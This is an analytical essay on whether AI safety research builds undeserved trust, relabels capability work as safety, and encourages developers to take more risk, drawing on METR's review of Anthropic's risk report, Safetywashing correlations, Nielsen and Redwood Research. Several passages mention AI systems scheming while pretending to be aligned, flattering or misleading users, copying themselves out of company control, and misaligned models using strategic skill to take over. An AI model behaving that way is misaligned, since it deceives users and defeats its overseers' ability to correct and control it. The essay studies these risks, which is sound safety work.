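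The list of signatories also doesn't show that the charges are true. In *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) considered the statement so vague that almost anyone could sign it. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, fears that Anthropic will force safety rules on everyone else, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded a rival, xAI. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for openly available models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong to sign.

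Hendrycks also said that many AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but didn't sign for fear of losing relationships or future funding. He didn't name them, so others can't check this. If it is true, outsiders who take these groups' silence as approval are mistaken. A company could then keep its reputation for safety for a while after the people best placed to judge it had changed their minds.

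### Does safety work reassure people more than it protects them?

Remmelt Ellen, who wants society to restrict the scaling of AI, argues that safety research inside an AI company leads people who might have restricted the company to leave it alone. The company needs staff, customers, investors and regulators to go along with it. They can't measure how safe its systems are, so they rely largely on what they hear. In Ellen's view, the research makes the systems look safer and can fix the faults that users notice, but it can't make such open-ended systems safe overall.

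We can write the net benefit of a piece of safety work as

$$a - kp$$

where $a$ is the reduction in risk that the work itself achieves, $p$ is the extra trust it creates and $k$ is the harm from whatever further development each unit of trust allows. Ellen thinks that $a$ is close to zero for general-purpose AI, because designers can't anticipate all the situations in which people will use it. Older industries make machines safe by first narrowing what they are for, and Ellen would welcome safety work that did this. If $a$ really is close to zero, even a little extra trust makes the work harmful.

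A philosopher who debated this with Ellen accepted that the conclusion follows but doubted the premises. The philosopher questioned $a$ because imperfect methods might keep AI under control long enough for it to help with the harder safety research, even if they would fail on much stronger systems. The philosopher also wasn't sure that $p$ is positive, since a team that monitors dangerous capabilities might alarm outsiders. Ellen replied that such a team is good marketing, because it implies that the company's systems are powerful enough to need one.

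The philosopher also objected that outsiders can rarely tell a brilliant safety team from a mediocre one. If both reassure them equally, doing the research better raises $a$ and leaves $p$ almost unchanged. Ellen called this a fair argument. It suggests that the trust comes mostly from the existence of a safety team, or from a few famous names, and much less from individual papers. The philosopher added that Ellen's view implies the companies should spend less on safety, and wanted very robust arguments before believing that.

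In a separate exchange, Ellen said the crux was whether safety researchers inside the companies would publicly expose bad practice. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, came close to doing this in September 2026, when he resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei answered with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Coxon's resignation is some evidence against Ellen, because an insider did make the company look less safe. But the Associated Press reported that both companies also used the resignation to advertise their safety efforts.

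### A low risk for the wrong reason

People can also be right that a system is fairly safe but wrong about why. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this judgement in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and wasn't confident that the company's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher.

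To see why the reason matters, suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a model is able to cause one multiplied by the chance that the safeguards then fail. With invented numbers:

| | Able to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, poor safeguards | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Strong model, excellent safeguards | 50% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Strong model, poor safeguards | 50% | 30% | 15% |

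The first two models deserve the same verdict today. But if a company with the first model builds a stronger one with the same safeguards, the result is the third model, which carries fifty times the risk. A customer or official who remembers only that an independent evaluator agreed the risk was low may expect the next model to be just as safe.

That could happen soon, since METR has also found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, according to the Los Angeles Times. A short summary can also easily leave out why METR judged the risk to be low. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz notes in the heading to his discussion of the review that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The heading is accurate and fairer than most headlines would be, but someone who read only that wouldn't learn what the low risk depended on.

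METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Safe enough by whose standard?

METR assessed whether the risk was low but did not settle how low it needs to be. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have been deciding this for themselves. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group, and are mainly concerned with military uses.

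In older safety engineering, society first decides how much risk to tolerate, and engineers then show that a particular system meets the limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that technologists in a democracy should measure the risks and let others decide what is acceptable. One common scale rates safety systems at four levels. At the lowest, a system may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%.

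A "safety case" is the argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI companies have borrowed the term and changed its meaning. Google DeepMind, for instance, describes using a safety case to help set a target for how robust its safeguards should be. In the older practice, the target comes first, and the safety case shows whether the system meets it. Other developers propose to show that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the phrase or giving a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They warn that an official who knows the older meaning may assume that a system with a "safety case" has met the older standard.

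Their comparison of documents convincingly shows that the meaning changed. But they don't identify an official who approved a system because of the confusion, so the effect on acceptance remains a plausible prediction.

AI developers could also answer that the older methods don't fit. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick, but nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, let alone give a failure rate for each. Khlaaf and Myers West would reply that this is a reason to approve each use separately, as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. That works well for a targeting system or a hospital adviser. It is harder to see how it would work for a danger that doesn't depend on the use, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. Khlaaf and Myers West consider such dangers speculative, but readers who take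 them seriously will see this as a problem.

### When is the credibility deserved?

One reply to these worries is that real safety gains should increase people's trust. If a method halves the number of dangerous answers, a customer who trusts the product more as a result has learned something true. Companies would also have less reason to make such gains if they got no credit for them.

This reply is right but incomplete without a way to tell deserved credibility from undeserved credibility. By one test, credibility is undeserved to the extent that people would have accepted the deployment just as readily if the safety method had not worked for that use.

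Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this more exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{signal})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{signal})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

A company might signal that a product is safe through a safety team's endorsement or a published risk report. Suppose a hospital committee initially thinks an AI adviser has a 50% chance of being safe enough. The company would obtain an endorsement for 90% of safe products, but also for 60% of unsafe ones, because the safety team never tests them on medical questions. An endorsement is therefore 1.5 times as likely for a safe product as for an unsafe one, so the committee should raise its confidence to 60%. If it acts as though it were 90% confident, 30 percentage points of that confidence are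 undeserved. If the company would get the endorsement whether or not the product was safe, the ratio is 1 and the committee should stay at 50%.

The test focuses on two facts that outsiders can sometimes discover: whether anybody tried the method on the use in question, and whether people would have heard about bad results. METR does fairly well on the second, since it published criticisms that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. This makes its partial agreement worth more than an endorsement from a group that fears losing its funding.

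Expensive safety measures can lend credibility too, because a company that only wanted to look safe would be less likely to take them. When a critic asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, Amodei listed things it had done for safety, such as heavily filtering biological questions, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these had come at substantial cost. The list is therefore a reason to believe that Anthropic is sincere, though it doesn't show that the filters work.

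### If the safety methods really work

Michael Nielsen's argument is harder to answer, because it applies even when people are right to trust a product. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that most discussion of the dangers of artificial superintelligence (ASI) focuses too much on whether it would escape human control. He thinks the deeper danger is the power ASI would give to whoever or whatever uses it.

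A system that understands the world deeply enough to cure diseases will also understand how to cause them. Nielsen fears that science may eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists. If one does, ASI could find it far sooner than people would, and make it available to people who lack the skill to find it themselves.

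A well-aligned ASI would refuse to help with this. Nielsen expects such refusals to protect us only for a time, because other people will build systems that don't refuse. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will want their own versions, and safeguards are cheap to remove. He cites researchers who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. He also thinks unrestricted systems are inherently easier to build, because understanding reality is a clear goal, whereas people will always disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal.

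Alignment makes AI easier to sell. Nielsen calls it market-supplied safety because companies pay for it to keep their products acceptable to customers, governments and the media. His main example is RLHF, which made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots and so helped to start the race towards ASI. He expects better alignment methods to keep each stronger generation of AI tolerable to society, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous power. But companies have little reason to pay for other kinds of safety, such as governments that can cope with ASI or defences against new weapons, so these fall behind. He concludes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

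In June 2025, Nielsen added a postscript to the essay because many readers had taken him to mean that nobody should align ASI. He replied that a swimmer with weak arms who wants to reach the Olympics would benefit from stronger arms, but would end up worse at swimming by training nothing else. Alignment is likewise one part of making ASI safe, and he thinks people have mistaken it for the whole. He adds that safety depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design, just as a town can't prevent fires by making safer matches. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar point about the setting in which a system operates, though they are dismissive of talk of superintelligence.

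Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the same institute as Nielsen, raised the stronger objection that if one ASI comes to dominate the world, whether it is aligned matters more than anything else. Nielsen replied that alignment would still get plenty of work because companies want it anyway. He thinks alignment work so far has brought ASI closer while probably making it less likely that a single system will dominate, though he admits the issue is very complicated. He also thinks it would be foolish to count on institutions adapting quickly enough, even though they have adapted before. Someone in 5000 BCE might have expected disaster if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet law and government improved enough to prevent it.

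Nielsen's argument has a tension that he doesn't fully resolve. If companies will pay for alignment anyway, one more safety researcher adds little to it, and so can't speed up AI very much either. Nielsen can still say that the researcher would do more good elsewhere, but that is a weaker claim than saying their alignment work makes extinction more likely. The stronger claim fits people who developed a method well before any company wanted it, or whose reputation changed what others would accept.

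Most of what Nielsen describes would also happen if the researchers were anonymous, so his argument is mainly about the direct effect, and it covers many more harms than Christiano considered. Reputation matters when society has to decide whether a stronger system is tolerable, particularly if few people can judge this for themselves.

Nielsen proposes a litmus test for safety work, which is whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He believes the second kind is nearly always more useful at the margin. Stopping a company's chatbot from insulting its customers is clearly the first kind, and screening orders for synthetic DNA the second.

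Many capability-relevant safety methods are useful for both oversight and AI development. A tool that finds errors in long technical answers could help an outside auditor check a company's claims. It could also help the company improve its next model, and the company will usually have more money and computing power to exploit it. So a method's effect may depend less on the method itself than on who can use it. Nielsen sees the same difficulty in governance. He expects governance work to rely more and more on AI, so people trying to build capacity outside the companies will also strengthen the companies, and he doesn't know how to avoid this.

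## Has the field come to count capability work as safety research?

Researchers can disagree in good faith about whether building a tool is safety work if it helps auditors check a company's claims and also helps the company build its next model. The answer affects who can apply for a safety grant and what a company can report as progress on safety. If researchers define safety work too broadly, most of the field's effort could go into making AI more capable while still being called safety research.

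### What would a shift look like?

If the field had come to count capability work as safety research, papers would limit their safety motivation to a paragraph in the introduction and report a higher score on a general test as their main result. Funders would pay for such results with money meant for safety, and safety teams would hire for the same skills as product teams. Critics would have to explain why a capability gain wasn't worth the risk, rather than researchers having to justify it.

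To show that the field has come to count capability work as safety research, we would need to see the boundary between the two move over time. Overlap alone isn't enough, because they have always shared methods. *Safetywashing*, the 2024 study by Ren, Basart and colleagues, gives two examples of such a shift. They say researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean grading the steps of a solution and improving mathematics scores. In research on whether image classifiers cope with noise and blur, early measures allowed for a model's general ability, but later work drifted back to measures that rewarded it. These examples are suggestive, but Ren and colleagues didn't count how many papers changed.

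### The safety–capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a standard in 2022 that would make such drift easier to spot. They note that a smarter model avoids more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it has bad aims, so a method that raises a safety score only by making the model smarter may not reduce the overall danger. They ask safety researchers to improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway as models got better. More cautious researchers can also aim to leave general capabilities roughly where they were.

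Researchers check this by measuring both safety and capability. For an image classifier, the safety metric could be how well it detects unusual inputs, and the capability metric could be its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted these two metrics for a range of models. More accurate models tended to detect unusual inputs better, but detection could also improve beyond that trend with little change in accuracy.

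The idea can be written as a formula. Let $f(c)$ be the safety score that the trend predicts for a model with capability $c$. A method that moves a model from capability $c$ and safety $s$ to $c'$ and $s'$ improves the balance by

$$[s' - f(c')] - [s - f(c)]$$

Suppose that each extra point of accuracy normally brings half a point of anomaly detection, and that a model scores 70 on accuracy and 60 on detection. A method that raises the scores to 80 and 65 does not improve the balance, because a ten-point gain in accuracy would normally raise detection to 65 anyway. Raising detection to 65 while accuracy stays at 70 would improve the balance by five points.

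Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", which can lead to a different conclusion. If a method raised accuracy to 80 and detection to 68, detection would be three points above the trend, but the ratio of detection to accuracy would fall from 0.857 to 0.85. The trend is a better guide because the ratio depends on the arbitrary scales of the two tests.

The standard also helps researchers choose topics. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. They steer safety researchers towards calibration and honesty because AI researchers in general already work on accuracy.

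Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply better models. That was a sensible division of labour in 2022, but it depends on the rest of the field developing the particular abilities that safety research needs.

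### Which safety tests mostly measure capability?

Ren and colleagues, who include both Hendrycks and Mazeika, looked for the same problem in existing safety tests. They gathered the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, with subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its total on that combination:

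$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, with higher results meaning safer models. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, and −100% means they are reversed. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

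| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations that an AI grader likes | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% |
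| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

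Scores on around half of the safety tests in the study correlated closely with general capability. Most of these scores also rose with the computing power used in training, so a company could have improved them by training a larger model. On some other tests, more capable models did worse. Ordinary progress aggravates the problems those tests measure, such as sycophancy, so work on reducing them is unlikely to be capability research labelled as safety.

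These percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier. Developers have since adopted new training techniques, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking safety tests whenever that happens.

### What the correlations can't show

A high correlation between test scores and capabilities across models doesn't show what a safety method does to any one model. Suppose a method adds ten points to every model's TruthfulQA score without changing capabilities. The ranking of the models stays the same, so the correlation is still 81.2%, but every model repeats fewer misconceptions.

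The study's results on calibration show how this works. One common measure is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. If $c$ is the model's confidence in an answer and $p(c)$ is how often answers given with that confidence are right, the Brier score has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(c) - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(c)(1 - p(c))\big]$$

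The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. The first part is therefore zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. Since lower is better, the more accurate model looks about five times as good.

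Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may still work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays much the same.

Researchers could therefore agree to hold the model constant whenever they test a safety method. Ren and colleagues expect such agreements to break down once a test becomes popular, because raising a model's capabilities is an easy way to improve its score. They would rather design tests that can't reward capability gains. That is good advice for test designers, but it doesn't show that any particular method failed to improve safety.

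Some of the correlation could come from safety work. The companies that spend most on computing power may also spend most on safety training, so their models would score well on both capability and safety tests. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since TruthfulQA had a 69.7% correlation with capabilities among models that had not gone through chat training.

Ren and colleagues claim more than their data support when they describe many scalable oversight methods as repackaged capability research. Their evidence is that GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of questions that oversight researchers use, mostly measure capability. But an oversight experiment can use the same questions to measure something else, such as how much better people judge answers with help, as Bowman and colleagues did in 2022. A more capable assistant doesn't necessarily help people judge better, because it may also be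 more persuasive when wrong. The criticism does apply to a paper that reports only better answers and calls this better oversight.

### Safety by association

Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability research passes for safety research. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching, so they report safety scores that rise with capability. Researchers applying for grants describe their work as safety because some funders pay for safety. And in "safety by association", people judge whether work is safety research by who produced it. Ren and colleagues write that some of this work is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capabilities paper.

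BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions where the text doesn't contain the answer, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. It also includes a comparison set where the text does contain the answer, and scores on this set have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. Google DeepMind mistakenly reported results on the comparison set as a safety measure, even though the test's designers had made its purpose clear.

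Safety by association is the most relevant to what others accept, because it depends on who did the work. If a well-known safety team publishes a way to improve mathematical reasoning, a student can take up the same topic and call it safety research without having to explain how it relates to safety. People may then keep using the label even when the work no longer serves whatever safety purpose the original team had.

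Ren and colleagues offer this as an observation about their field and don't test it. They could have shown reviewers the same abstract under different authors' names and asked whether it was safety research. They do report that scalable oversight became popular among researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, but attracted little interest elsewhere. We would expect this if people were following respected members of their own community, but also if they shared the same worries about AI.

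Hendrycks has a stake in this because he supplied the idea for the study and had already been arguing for other research topics. The correlations don't depend on his motives, but "safety by association" is his side's explanation for why its rivals are popular.

### Are company safety teams building products?

Jessica Dai, then a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley, suspects in *The Artificiality of Alignment* that the money matters more. Dai argues that alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic often becomes "product development in disguise". Both companies train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Anthropic advertises Claude as having these qualities. Dai compares RLHF to the focus groups companies have long used to design products.

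Dai also looks at the principles in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which an AI judge uses to pick the answer that "indicates" or "implies" that a system has good aims. A model could satisfy these by sounding well-intentioned. Dai accepts that alignment research may help with some real harms and doesn't ask anyone to stop doing it, but doubts it is a coincidence that the main research directions suit the companies' products so well.

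It might be one, though. Working brakes help a car company sell cars, but they also make the cars safer. Dai's argument, like Nielsen's about market-supplied safety, is about which safety work a company will pay for, not whether that work is useful.

A better test would look at problems a company can ignore without losing customers. If safety teams publish a lot on those, money can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could get a rough answer by counting how many of a team's papers a purely commercial company would have funded, though people would disagree about many of them. Dai's essay discusses a few prominent methods and doesn't attempt a count.

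Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, lists such problems. One is scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. A scheming system would look at least as good to customers as an honest one. Another is poor judgement on questions where nobody finds out quickly whether the answer was right. Greenblatt and Stastny want safety researchers to help AI get better at this kind of judgement.

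### Speeding up the capabilities that alignment needs

Greenblatt and Stastny expect that people will eventually be too slow to manage the risks of advanced AI themselves and will have to hand nearly all the work to AI systems, including aligning the next generation of systems and making strategic decisions. They think doing this in a hurry would be extremely dangerous and would much rather have more time, but if there is no more time, they think it may be the best option left.

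Some safety researchers would prefer to hand over safety research to the weakest AI that can do it, because a weaker system is less likely to be scheming and easier to oversee. But a system might become very good at programming and AI research long before it is any good at philosophy, strategy or untidy conceptual problems. Companies will improve programming anyway because they can test it quickly, but they have less reason to work on the other skills. If everyone has to wait for those skills to appear by themselves, the first AI that can take over safety research may already be dangerously capable in other ways.

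The proposal is therefore to bring forward the date when AI can do safety research by more than the date when it becomes more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika's balance makes the same comparison with test scores instead of dates. Suppose AI would normally become more dangerous in month 33 and able to do safety research in month 36. If researchers bring the danger forward by two months and the safety ability by six, the ability arrives in month 30, one month before the danger. But if the same techniques bring both forward by six months, the danger still arrives three months before the help, and everyone has six fewer months to prepare.

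Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general speed-up may be unavoidable, but they are much less keen on making AI more useful in general, which they say would clearly accelerate AI progress. Their suggestions include training models on forecasting and on games with a lot of uncertainty, where results can be scored, then testing whether the skills carry over to harder questions. Developers could also collect examples and feedback from people who are good at conceptual work. A project housed at Redwood has already set out to measure and improve language models' reasoning about questions with no known answer, with philosophy as the main example.

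Wei Dai suggests a different target, skill at strategy, in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. An AI good enough at strategy might recognise that it is too dangerous for AI systems to keep building better versions of themselves, and help people arrange a pause. Wei Dai had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but thinks strategy may be easier because the goal is clearer and developers can build up from simpler kinds of strategy. The AI would persuade and advise people instead of refusing to work, since a company could probably train it not to refuse.

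Wei Dai warns that the plan works only if AI systems of roughly human ability are already aligned, because better strategic skill would help misaligned ones take over. One person who replied to the proposal worried that companies would train their models to underestimate the risks of building more capable AI. Another pointed out that plenty of people already understand that racing to superintelligence is unwise, but lack the power to coordinate everyone else. A third expected strategic skill to improve along with general capabilities anyway, so deliberate work on it would add little.

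Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that governments restrict only the most dangerous AI capabilities and reward helpful ones with grants, prizes and promises to buy them. If governments did this, companies would have a strong financial reason to call capabilities helpful when they aren't.

### Can this work be both tractable and harmless?

One critic of these proposals points out that the weaknesses holding back alignment research also hold back AI research in general. A model that reasons badly about open-ended questions is a poor alignment researcher, and it is also bad at choosing experiments that would lead to a better model. The critic doubts that anyone can make a model better at alignment research without also making it better at AI research in general. Telling a model to think step by step, which once looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, helped with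 many kinds of task and encouraged the development of models trained to reason.

The critic adds that supporters sometimes hold three beliefs that don't fit together:

1. Safety researchers can make real progress on these abilities.
2. The same abilities are useful for building more capable AI.
3. The work won't speed up AI much, because companies have already found all the easy improvements.

If the first two are true, companies must have missed some useful improvements, so the third is false. Greenblatt and Stastny can mostly avoid this problem, since they think companies neglect these abilities and admit that there may be some acceleration. Their argument then depends on the overlap being small. The critic says that a clear example of a technique that improved a narrow ability in a language model but didn't help elsewhere would be a reason to reconsider.

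Supporters could instead argue that the harm is small because companies will soon develop the same abilities anyway. But that would make the benefit small too, which is why replaceability couldn't justify RLHF either.

The critic also thinks trust is a bigger obstacle than skill. Current models can flatter and mislead users, and the critic doesn't think getting better at philosophy is enough reason to hand them safety research. Greenblatt and Stastny would agree that alignment is necessary, and mostly set scheming aside as a separate problem. They and the critic disagree over what to do first. The critic regards accelerating these abilities as an unnecessary risk when direct work on alignment looks equally promising, but isn't certain that accelerating them would do more harm than good.

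What companies do with the improvement also matters. A responsible company could use better judgement to hand safety research over to a weaker, safer model. A company that keeps training until a fixed date would end up with a model that is just as powerful and a better strategist. If companies never hand safety research over to AI, people will still have to check everything, so the main effect may be to make scheming models more dangerous.

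*A note about differential technological development* makes a broader objection, arguing that research is usually harmful if it advances capabilities, even when it advances alignment more. The argument relies on the claim, which Christiano doubted, that some alignment research has to happen in sequence. Suppose that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of work, and that 100 of these consist of four projects that each take one person 25 years and can't be sped up by adding people. Even if a piece of research saves 50 person-years on the other work, bringing dangerous AI forward by a year leaves one year less for those four projects.

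Greenblatt and Stastny's plan could get around this problem if it worked. They think AI systems might run more than thirty times as fast as people. At thirty times the speed, a 25-year project would take ten months, though someone would first have to trust the AI with it.

### Does it depend on who uses the method?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has long worked on existential risk, argues that whether research in any technical area of AI is safe depends on who uses it. People can misuse any advance in alignment. For example, an AI that reliably does what its user intends can help that user build an unsafe AI by writing the code. He also says that advances in safety and alignment almost always make AI arrive sooner, because companies quickly use them to ship products and to build better tools for their own developers.

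Critch doesn't think this is always bad. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was coming. He concludes that researchers should work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them, instead of looking for a field where they needn't worry.

This exposes a gap in Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard. Researchers can measure how a method affects a model's safety and capability scores, but the results will be the same whether a regulator or a reckless company uses the method. The standard is still useful for catching methods that don't improve safety at all. When a method passes, researchers also need to consider who can afford to use it and whether anyone outside the companies will have access to it.

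Some readers thought Critch was attacking a view few people hold. One replied that most alignment researchers believe only that their work is likely to help under current conditions. Another accepted that all alignment research has other uses but said this was no excuse for not doing it. This reader argued that having avoided contributing to those other uses would be little comfort if advanced AI arrived and nobody had a good plan for aligning it.

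These replies are right that some overlap is unavoidable in the field as a whole, since tools for looking inside a model can help researchers find deception and also help engineers improve the model. But people can easily use this point to excuse a particular project whose overlap was avoidable. Researchers still have to compare that project with the other safety work they could have done.

### Was the field led by example or by money?

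Money probably explains most of why some methods grew more than others. In Ren and colleagues' study, the safety properties most closely tied to capability include giving answers that people like and getting facts right. Customers will pay for both, so companies had reason to want them without a respected researcher's approval.

Money explains the newest proposals less well. If Greenblatt and Stastny are right that companies neglect philosophy and strategy, the people who want to accelerate AI's abilities in those areas aren't responding to market demand. They seem to be responding to arguments from respected members of their own community. That isn't quite a norm effect, because the same arguments might have persuaded just as many people if they had come from an unknown author.

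The example set by safety researchers seems to have mattered more than commercial demand in getting capability work called safety research. Companies may want better mathematical reasoning for commercial reasons, but those reasons can't make academics call the result safety research. Academics are more likely to do so if safety teams do the work and describe it that way. Money also has some influence on the label, through grants and public relations, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the researchers' example.

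*What just happened?*, an essay about the alignment community, argues that incentives, or just a strong wish to have an impact, lead people to favour whichever possibilities suit them. It says that people inside AI companies therefore engaged in motivated reasoning about what would have happened without their alignment work. According to the essay, the community dealt with this badly and failed to stop a "gradual erosion of the boundary" between alignment and capability research. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* explains that such reasoning is hard to correct because most of the ways a project might help alignment haven't happened yet, so a clever person can reach whatever conclusion they like.

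On this account, a company's money gives its researchers a reason to believe that their work is good for safety, and their reputations then help persuade everyone else. This is plausible, and if true, it would make estimates of what would have happened otherwise less trustworthy from people inside the companies than from equally informed outsiders. But the evidence is mostly testimony from people who dislike the result. We can be much more confident that many popular safety tests in 2024 measured capability than that the field has moved towards capability work since it began.

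## Do safer methods lead developers to take more risk?

A safety method can work as intended and still leave the world no safer, because developers may respond by taking more risk. If the method makes each release less likely to go wrong, a company may release more models, use them for more dangerous tasks or spend less time checking them. This response is called risk compensation, and it can also happen when a safeguard only makes each step seem safer.

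Risk compensation can occur even when nobody has a good reputation or is mistaken about a product. A company that releases more models because they have become safer may judge every one of them correctly. In moral hazard, by contrast, people take more risk because somebody else will bear the loss. The two can occur together in AI, since a company that causes a catastrophe will suffer only a small part of the harm.

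### How many extra deployments cancel a safety gain?

Suppose that each deployment has a probability $p$ of causing a serious accident, and that a company makes $n$ deployments that fail independently. The chance of at least one accident is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np$$

as long as $np$ is small. If a new method halves $p$ and the company responds by making $n'$ deployments, the total becomes $n'p/2$. This is lower than before only if $n'$ is less than $2n$.

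| | Risk per deployment | Deployments | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the method | 0.1% | 20 | 2% |
| After, with no response | 0.05% | 20 | 1% |
| After, with half as many again | 0.05% | 30 | 1.5% |
| After, with twice as many | 0.05% | 40 | 2% |
| After, with three times as many | 0.05% | 60 | 3% |

The company may also trust the safer systems with more important work, so that each accident does more damage. If $L$ is the damage from one accident, the expected damage is $npL$. Halving $p$ while $n$ and $L$ each rise by half multiplies it by

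$$0.5 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = 1.125$$

so expected damage goes up by 12.5%, although neither increase would have cancelled the gain by itself.

Real deployments often aren't independent, because thousands of customers may use the same model with the same flaw. Adding customers then barely changes the chance of an accident but makes any accident bigger. Extra deployments also bring benefits, so a complete offset isn't necessarily bad. That depends on whether the people who benefit are also the ones who would suffer the accidents.

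### Useful enough to deploy, not safe enough to trust

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks partly aligned systems are the dangerous ones, a problem he calls the "ditch of danger" in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what anybody wants. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, even though nobody understands how it works and it still isn't trustworthy. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner $1 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths in a population of about eight billion.

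*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the same problem the "dangerous valley" and distinguishes it from a false sense of security. A developer in the valley could know the exact risk and still deploy.

For example, suppose a company would gain $1 billion by deploying a system and lose $10 billion in a disaster, so it deploys if the risk is below 10%. Society would gain $5 billion and lose $500 billion, so deployment is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 1%. At a risk of 20%, the company does not deploy. If a safety method lowers the risk to 5%, the company deploys, and society has an expected net loss of $20 billion. If another method then lowers the risk to 0.5%, society has an expected net gain of $2.5 billion.

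Both methods made the system safer, but the first did harm and the second did good. That is as much a reason to develop the second method as to avoid developing the first, but the people who publish the first can't guarantee that anyone will find the second. Guest and colleagues would let regulators block deployments that carry more risk than society accepts. They still expect support for alignment work to be highly beneficial if institutions deal with problems like this one.

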